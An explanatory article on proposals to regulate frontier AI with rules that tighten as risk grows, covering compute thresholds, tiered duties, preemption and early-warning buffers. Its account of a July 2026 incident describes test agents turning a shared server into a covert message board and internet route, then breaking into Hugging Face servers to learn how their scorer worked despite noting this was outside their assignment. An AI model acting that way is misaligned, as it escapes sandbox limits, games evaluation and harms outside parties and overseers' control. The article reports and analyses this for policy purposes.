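# Government regulation of frontier AI and the proposals to make it scale with risk

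## What are frontier AI models, and why are governments asked to regulate them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarize a contract or answer questions about chemistry. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the leading models. Policy documents call these companies frontier developers, though many rules also set a revenue or spending threshold. The companies have largely decided for themselves how much safety work to do. During 2026, several of them asked governments to replace this arrangement with binding law whose requirements become stricter as models become more dangerous. In early December 2026, the United States still had no national law of this kind, although several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, according to the Associated Press'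 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Training compute, copies and internal use

A developer makes a model by training it, which means adjusting its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until the model does well at predicting text and completing tasks. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are large enough that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than three hundred years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips running together with no loss of speed would need about twelve days.

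Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it, whereas a model's abilities can be discovered only through testing. Compute also loosely tracks ability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says more than a decade of evidence supports "scaling laws", the observed pattern that general capability rises with computing power. Anthropic's companion proposal of June 2026, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would accordingly cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only at large companies. But compute measures what went into a model, and two models of similar size can behave quite differently.

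After training, a model's weights are stored in a file that the company can copy. The company can serve millions of people with one model by running thousands of copies at once on different machines, each answering a different customer. A thief who takes the weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's monitoring. A copy that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, is called an agent.

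AI companies test and use their models internally before releasing them, and Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. Some models are never released. An internal research model drove the July 2026 break-in described below, and a rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to it.

### The four dangers

Most proposals concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage. A draft federal bill from Anthropic puts numbers on it. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's June proposal names four sources of such harm:

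- Biological weapons: a model without safeguards could make it cheaper and easier for an attacker to develop a dangerous virus.
- Cyberattacks: a model could find and exploit flaws in the software behind hospitals, banks and power grids faster than anyone repairs them.
- Loss of control: an AI system could act in ways its developer never authorized, and the developer might be unable to stop it.
- Automated AI research: models that do the work of AI researchers could bring on the other three dangers faster than people can prepare for them.

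The evidence for these risks is uneven. Cyber capability is the best documented, and in 2026 there was also a limited case of agents getting out of their developer's control. On biology, Amodei only forecast in June that such risks "may soon follow". Automated research does no direct harm, but it matters because it can speed up AI development. The Anthropic draft that Baker Botts describes does not list it among the grounds for blocking a model. OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI drives the next generations of AI, "is not happening today", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

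### Commitments, frameworks and rules

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without breaking the law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed one in September 2026. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but the Associated Press describes it as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It typically sets capability thresholds. For example, if a model can give significant help in making a biological weapon, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. Safeguards include refusals, monitoring, protection against theft and limits on who gets access. Access limits can be fine-grained. In October 2026, Anthropic sorted security professionals into three levels of access to its models'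 cyber abilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Two kinds of document show whether a developer follows its framework. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and assesses the risk that remains across all of a developer's models with safeguards in place. Because the developer writes both, many proposals add an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the models or reviews the developer's risk assessments. The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

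A binding rule is one that a government can enforce with a fine or an order to stop. In practice, binding rules and company policies overlap. California and New York, for example, have passed laws that require developers to publish a safety framework, but the company still writes it. Much of the current debate is about whether to go further and let public authorities set some of the standards and act when a model fails to meet them.

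### Preemption

In a federal country, lawmakers must also decide whether national or state rules apply. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, while a federal ceiling overrides them. The distinction matters in the United States because the states legislated first, so a weak federal ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

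Congress has not settled whether a federal AI law should override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. By December, three serious House and Senate proposals left stronger state laws in place, a change that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Anthropic takes a position in between. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and in that case its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

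### Why the demand grew in 2026

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind that decision. The researchers put the model in an isolated computing environment with a piece of software and its source code, asked it to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. It found flaws unknown to the developers in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security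 training asked the model for an attack overnight and had one in the morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer can build a dangerous capability without intending to.

Outsiders could check little of it at first, since more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the serious rating. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objected to being told to trust the company. The reviewers' figures don't compare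 Mythos with other models, although Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Schneier's doubt does not clearly help skeptics of regulation, because if other models are just as good at finding flaws, one company's restraint protects very little. Repairs are also slow. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, it could count only 75 as patched by May 22.

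The July incident began as a safety test. OpenAI was running agents, under reduced safeguards, through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from one shared server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on their tasks turned that server into a message board and then into a route to the internet. On July 10, one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents used such credentials together with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*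 (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

No human directed the attack, and it gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some noted in their recorded reasoning that the target was outside their assignment, but continued anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if its motive was not destructive, that is little reassurance that such agents can be controlled. OpenAI called the episode a "warning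 shot". One of its teams had observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that exposed the affair came only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Size alone does not explain which models took part. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. That share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI ran. Greenblatt was one of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and did not assess the company's safeguards or its own inquiry, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says the text notes any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions. It also admits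 that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason for that concern.

Calls for binding rules began before the July break-in. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because, according to Amodei, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. In June 2026, citing Mythos Preview, he wrote that it was time for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. By July 16, before OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own agents, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted oversight of a small class of frontier models, though they disagreed about who should have the final say.

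The incident added to the pressure for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work over the summer, and on September 9 OpenAI said that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". It endorsed California bills that it had previously declined to back, citing the recent jump in capabilities. The same day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking outside systems during testing. Reuters notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither is disinterested. Voters were uneasy too. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.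 The case for binding rules rests on what more capable models could do, because, as Baker Botts points out, none of the incidents that the laboratories had disclosed by early November caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

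## What would it mean for regulation to scale with risk?

A rule scales with risk if it demands more as the danger grows. Few people oppose this principle when it is stated so loosely. The experts who advised California after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 asked for rules "commensurate with the associated risk", as Jackson reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (2025). People disagree about what should increase with risk. A law can apply to more companies, give them more duties, require stronger evidence of safety, or give the state more power over them, and each of these can change without the others.

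### Four things that can rise

A law's coverage could scale with risk. It might first apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models, then extend to smaller companies once training is cheap enough for them to build models with the same abilities. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June initially bases coverage on compute and money, but allows for a capability threshold later because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

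Duties range from publishing a safety framework, to mandatory tests and outside evaluation, to security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

The standard of evidence gets less attention and may matter more. At the low end, a company reports that its own tests found nothing alarming. Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) required more at higher levels of danger. Attacks on the model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, would have to fail, and a promise to carry them out would not be enough. For still more capable models, the company expected to need an "affirmative case", an argument that the model is safe. When tests are inconclusive, a strong standard makes the company wait, while a weak one lets it release the model.

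Government powers range from fining a developer for a false report to ordering it to stop a release or shut down a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the proposals OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026 differ on whether deployment can be blocked. Anthropic's lets the government block it, while OpenAI's does not give the evaluator that power.

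California's 2025 transparency law leaves companies to produce the safety evidence. The recommendations Governor Newsom released on November 18, 2026 would increase companies' duties, the evidence required and the state's powers together. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain authority to order an emergency shutdown.

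### From biosafety levels to the regulatory ladder

The idea of matching precautions to danger in numbered levels came to AI from laboratories that handle germs. American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels, each adding practices, equipment and building controls to the one below. The manual that defines them, CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, first appeared in 1984. Its fifth edition (2009) describes itself as advisory, although legislation has made compliance mandatory in some circumstances. According to Lab Manager, a trade publication, the level follows from a risk assessment of the work, so the same organism can call for different levels depending on what researchers do with it and in what volume.

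Anthropic loosely based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, on biosafety levels. A chess program would be at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1). Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to be useful to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. If Anthropic could not meet the safeguards for a level, it would pause training or delay release. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the upper AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define its tests before training ASL-3 models.

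The following month, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government gave the practice a general name, "responsible capability scaling", in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, tell the authorities when a model reached one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The government offered this as a set of options and said it was not mandating anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British request, called the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called such company policies a "prototype" for regulation, which governments could refine into testing and auditing regimes.

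One early criticism was that the levels weren't based on numbers. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance. The literature it surveyed puts the highest tolerable frequency of an event killing at least 1,000 people somewhere between once in 10,000 years and once in ten billion years. The report judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that, and called for a government or industry body to standardize them. A range spanning six powers of ten gives a regulator little guidance, but using it at least requires the regulator to consider how much risk is acceptable, which a list of capabilities leaves open.

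The phrase "regulatory ladder" comes from Anthropic's February 24, 2026 announcement of the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company's goals included a policy roadmap with concrete proposals for such a ladder, which it defined as "policies that scale with increasing risk". A companion document, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, uses the phrase "requirements that scale with risk" and outlines the steps. Under its outline, today's models need transparency and basic oversight. More capable models need rigorous external testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight, and the most advanced may need something closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance.

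Anthropic wrote the scheme for itself. It became a proposal for governments partly because Anthropic had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and doubted that any company could meet the strictest safeguards alone.

Anthropic soon changed its view of what current models require. The May 2026 version of the roadmap still called for transparency and basic oversight. By June, Anthropic's chief executive wanted binding rules modeled on those for aviation, and he warned that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" resemble weaponizable nuclear materials.

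### Fixed tiers and ladders

A law with a fixed tier classifies each system once, using a threshold such as an amount of training compute, and imposes the same duties on every system above it until the legislature changes them. Developers know their duties in advance, and no official has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Under a ladder, a developer's duties rise as its models improve, so someone has to keep measuring the models' capabilities.

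A fixed threshold can cover models that pose little risk. According to Jackson, Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed targeted all large models regardless of risk. A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more compute when it runs, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

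Companies may also find ways around a fixed threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a preprint that adapts banking rules to AI, argues that banks did this before regulators introduced requirements that vary with the economic cycle. It proposes buffers that tighten when AI capabilities rise quickly and relax in calmer periods. The trigger would be an index that combines the recent pace of progress at the leading laboratories, failures on danger tests declared in advance, and the rate of improvement on standard tasks.

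Duties that scale with risk should be able to fall as well as rise. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to move from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if defenses improved or the dangerous information became widely available. The spread of equally dangerous models from other companies did not count as a reason, because every developer could then cite the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

This flexibility gives an agency discretion over when a model has reached the next step, and the agency can judge badly or show favoritism. Setting every requirement in advance avoids that, but the requirements may be the wrong ones. Amodei says his company found with its voluntary policy that requirements which turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is surely a figure of speech, but the problem is real, and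 it is a reason to decide early in law who holds which powers and leave technical detail until later.

### One model line over three years

Suppose that a company releases one new model a year, and that the law follows a ladder for cyber risk.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tests show | The model writes ordinary software but finds few serious flaws | It finds serious flaws and, with an expert's help, turns some into attacks | It breaks into a simulated company network unaided |
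| The developer's duties | Publish a safety framework and test results, and report incidents | Also give an outside evaluator access to the model and the full risk report | Also wait for the evaluator's finding before release |
| Evidence required | The company's own tests find nothing alarming | The evaluator finds the company's risk assessment sound | The evaluator finds that the safeguards withstand determined attack |
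| State power | Fine the company for false or missing reports | Order it to redo an inadequate evaluation | Block release until the safeguards pass |

In year three, the evaluator gets around the safeguards in two days, and the agency blocks the release. The company can strengthen the safeguards and try again, or ask permission to supply the model only to vetted security firms. If the law had still imposed only its year-one duties, the company could have published a report describing the new ability and released the model the same day.

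The table leaves out the months in which the year-three model already exists and employees are using it. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered this period by separating the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as theft or an escape during internal use. Precautions against theft and escape determined whether training could continue.

New tools or further training may also give the year-one model abilities that only the year-two model had before. The British guidance suggested a fresh risk assessment after such changes, and Anthropic committed to testing every three months to catch them.

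### Can anyone see the danger in time?

The example assumes that tests reveal a danger before release and that abilities arrive one step at a time. There is evidence against both assumptions.

The British guidance called for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. It acknowledged that the science of testing was probably not good enough to detect every risk this way. Anthropic's announcement of February 2026 described this problem in practice as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies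 finished.

An evaluator in year two may therefore have no decisive findings, and whether duties rise will then depend on the standard of evidence. A rule that requires proof of danger may leave duties unchanged for years. Duties would rise sooner, and sometimes needlessly, if the trigger were that the developer could no longer show the model was safe. Anthropic added safeguards to its own models before it was sure they were necessary, but it admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

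Amodei told the 2023 summit that the general trend in AI progress was predictable but that specific skills, including dangerous ones, were not. He compared AI to a car whose next model might spontaneously gain a rocket boost. Claude Mythos Preview's sudden success at building attacks on Firefox fits that description.

Smooth progress in general ability can produce such jumps. If an attack requires ten steps in a row, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If the chance for each step rises to 95%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 60%. A regulator who tracked only completed attacks would see almost none at first, then a sharp increase.

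### How far models move while a rule stands still

Suppose that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, and that revising a rule takes two years, long enough for six doublings. If models could handle one-hour tasks when lawmakers wrote the rule, they could handle 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the time the revision came into force. If the doubling took eight months, they could handle eight-hour tasks. Task length doesn't measure risk, but lawmakers who fit their strictest requirements to current models will be regulating quite different ones two years later.

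More frequent reviews narrow the gap but don't close it. Anthropic's June framework would have an agency reconsider, at least once a year, which developers the law covers. At the same four-month pace, models would still change eightfold between annual reviews.

California shows that a two-year delay is realistic. The bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside systems, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require both, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislatures can move quickly once they are alarmed, and by late November he had draft bills and wanted them passed within 30 days, before he left office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.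 But the state was responding to incidents that had already happened, and a ladder is supposed to take effect before they do. Other states also started low. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

### Early-warning thresholds

The usual response to these problems is to set a warning threshold below the dangerous level. The UK government recommended such "buffer" thresholds, and Anthropic's 2023 policy quantified them. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for the warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level.

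The gap between those two numbers provides the protection. If a model just misses the warning line, its effective compute will have grown at most fourfold by the next test. It will then be over the warning line, but would still need at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The company must then have the next set of safeguards ready, or pause. Anthropic also made the response easy to trigger. In its autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it had to pass only half the tasks to trigger the response.

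A margin measured in compute works only if dangerous ability grows roughly in step with compute, which the ten-step attack gives reason to doubt. A sixfold margin is also short. In 2023 Amodei put the growth in available computation at eightfold a year. At that rate the margin lasts a little over ten months, and less if training methods also improve. That may be enough time to install safeguards that are already designed, but not to draft, negotiate and pass a law. Early warning can therefore make tiered regulation work only if the stricter tiers are already in law, or if an agency has the authority to set their details.

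The method has a cost as well, since some of the models it holds back will turn out to be harmless.

### Uses, liability and prohibition

Some critics would regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves. Developers could then experiment freely, and the rules would apply to the hospital, bank or employer that uses a model. Biosafety offers this view some support, since a laboratory's safety level depends on the work done there as well as the organism. Rules on uses can also cover ordinary harms. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model over AI-powered fraud or a danger to only a few people.

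Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that rules on uses can burden innovation as much as rules on models, because compliance costs deter customers. They also object to rules on models, because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, and they expect the legal triggers to be hard to update. They would instead regulate the large companies themselves, as American law does in insurance and finance. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports their approach over use-based rules, because no customer was involved. However, regulating companies settles only who is covered, and a legislature would still have to decide how the companies' duties increase with risk.

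Liability would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause, so payments would rise with the damage. Legislators would not have to guess at thresholds, and the company, which knows the most about its model, would make the decisions. This appeals to people who think, as Amodei partly does, that regulators often lack the information to make good choices. But developers would pay only after the harm was done, and no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

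It is also unsettled who is liable for an attack that no human directed. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Liability can coexist with requirements that scale with risk. The vetoed California bill combined clearer liability with audits, and Anthropic's framework says compliance alone should not protect a company from claims under state law.

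The argument for prohibiting the most advanced development until developers show it is safe rests on the weaknesses of testing. If test results are ambiguous, abilities appear suddenly and the damage is irreversible, then tiered rules that fall behind the technology even once may do so when the danger is greatest. Mother Jones reports that some members of Congress have proposed a pause in frontier development. California's recommendations include a narrower measure, a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

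A ban could last indefinitely if lifting it requires affirmative evidence that a model is safe, which Anthropic wrote in 2023 was generally not possible to produce. The ban would forgo the benefits of better models, including better defenses, and would not bind developers in other countries. Anthropic's roadmap accordingly rejects policies that would slow AI in democracies relative to autocracies, a position that also suits its interests as a company selling AI. Supporters of a ban can answer that developers should not build a system if nobody knows how to show it is safe. Regulation that scales with risk also becomes a ban if its last step requires proof of safety before training continues, so the two camps largely disagree about how soon a ban should apply.

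## Which developers and models would the rules cover?

A rule for frontier AI needs an entry test to determine which developers and models it covers. CSIS compared state and international frameworks and found that they agree on methods such as transparency and risk assessment but differ on what to govern. The four main tests are based on training compute, revenue, research spending and a model's measured capability. Most American proposals combine a compute test with a test of revenue, research spending or both.

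### Compute, money and capability

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of data it learned from in a single number, but call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A developer can work out the number before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the EU's AI Act relies on this, since training takes considerable planning, so companies should know in advance that they will cross the compute threshold. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can also track the resources that large training runs consume, and so see which companies are scaling up.

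A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance. This is one of the stated aims of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law counts a company's gross revenue from every source, including its affiliates. A large retailer that trained a frontier model would therefore enter the higher tier immediately, while an AI laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lower tier however capable its model was.

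A test based on research spending can cover that laboratory, because nobody has yet built a leading model cheaply. It also exempts most start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, who is sponsoring a federal bill with such a test, said the bill would apply only to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

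Of the four criteria, measured capability is the closest to what lawmakers worry about and the hardest to write into law. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of models are still poorly understood and may emerge during training, when testing is most difficult. They add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) listed performance on evaluations among the possible entry criteria, but the company's June 2026 framework starts with only compute and money.

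### How to estimate training compute

For a dense model, in which every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in processing every piece of text, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

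Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well above a threshold of 10^25 operations and well below one of 10^26. At the same size, the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

Training compute depends on a model's design as well as its size. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, training it on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would fall below both thresholds. The formula also covers only the main training run, so the developer has to add the compute used in any later training.

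### Three developers under four sets of rules

The AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The upper level is for models with "systemic risk" and carries duties to assess and reduce that risk. In the text in force in July 2026, the Act presumes that a model belongs at this level if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

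SB 53 and the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, start at 10^26 training operations. They then use financial thresholds to sort developers into tiers.

The three developers below are invented. Each sells its models in Europe and California, earns all its revenue from AI, and has had steady revenue and spending for three years. The FRONTIER Act uses totals for the previous 36 months, so the annual figures below have to be tripled for its row.

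| | Start-up | Research laboratory | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for its largest model | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $80 million | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Annual AI research and development | $300 million | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| California's SB 53: over 10^26; "large" if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Outside | Lower tier | "Large" |
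| EU AI Act: over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Upper level | Upper level | Upper level |
| Anthropic's framework: over 10^25, and either over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research and development | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| FRONTIER Act: over 10^26; "large" if revenue exceeds $50 million and AI spending is at least $1 billion over 36 months; "very large" at over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Outside | Lowest tier | "Very large" |

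The large company meets every test, so the choice of test affects only the other two. The start-up falls under Europe's upper level of rules but is not covered by any of the three American texts. It could ask the Commission to lift the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose one, as described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

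The laboratory is the more troubling case because its model took five times as much compute as the start-up's and may be as dangerous as the large company's. Yet it avoids the heavier duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it has barely begun to sell anything. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so even $6 billion of spending doesn't trigger the heavier duties until three-year revenue passes $50 million. Anthropic would require a developer to meet only one of the tests, which would cover the laboratory. This is the better rule because some developers may use their best models internally before they sell them.

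Changing the cutoffs can change which developers are covered. In 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million, and a year later it proposed $500 million, the figure in SB 53. A developer with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations would have been covered under the first proposal, but under the second only if its research budget exceeded $1 billion.

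The EU can also cover a dangerous model that falls below its compute threshold. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act gives an official a comparable power.

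### Why a compute line ages

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the same drop would take about 1.3 years. In general, a tenfold drop takes log(10) ÷ log(g) years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

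That rate is difficult to measure because researchers have to compare models of equal ability from different years, and the tests of ability keep becoming too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and is about 50% when the two are equal. The resulting estimates of efficiency growth were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

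The uncertainty is considerable. The researchers found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That improvement came from both better methods and bigger training runs, and separating their effects requires further assumptions. The method also treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Efficiency could therefore improve faster in a dangerous skill, such as hacking, than in general ability. A regulator who relied on the average would then lower the threshold too late.

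A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more companies cross it, including some well behind the leaders. Critics raised this against SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its sponsors responded by adding a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. This requirement exempts ordinary companies with cheap training runs, but it also exempts dangerous models once they can be trained for less than that amount.

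Lawmakers can provide for a threshold to be updated after a law passes. The European Commission may amend the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. The official would have to take more efficient algorithms into account, yet efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the thresholds. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the bill passed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If it grew sixfold every year, the same ability would take less than 3 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Only Congress could then extend the rules to such models.

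### Reinforcement learning, thinking time and distillation

Developers increasingly improve models in ways that training compute measures poorly. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. Shortly after Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, which was trained this way to reason before answering. It beat other leading models at mathematics and coding, though many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run. The smaller o1-mini also outperformed many of those leading models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

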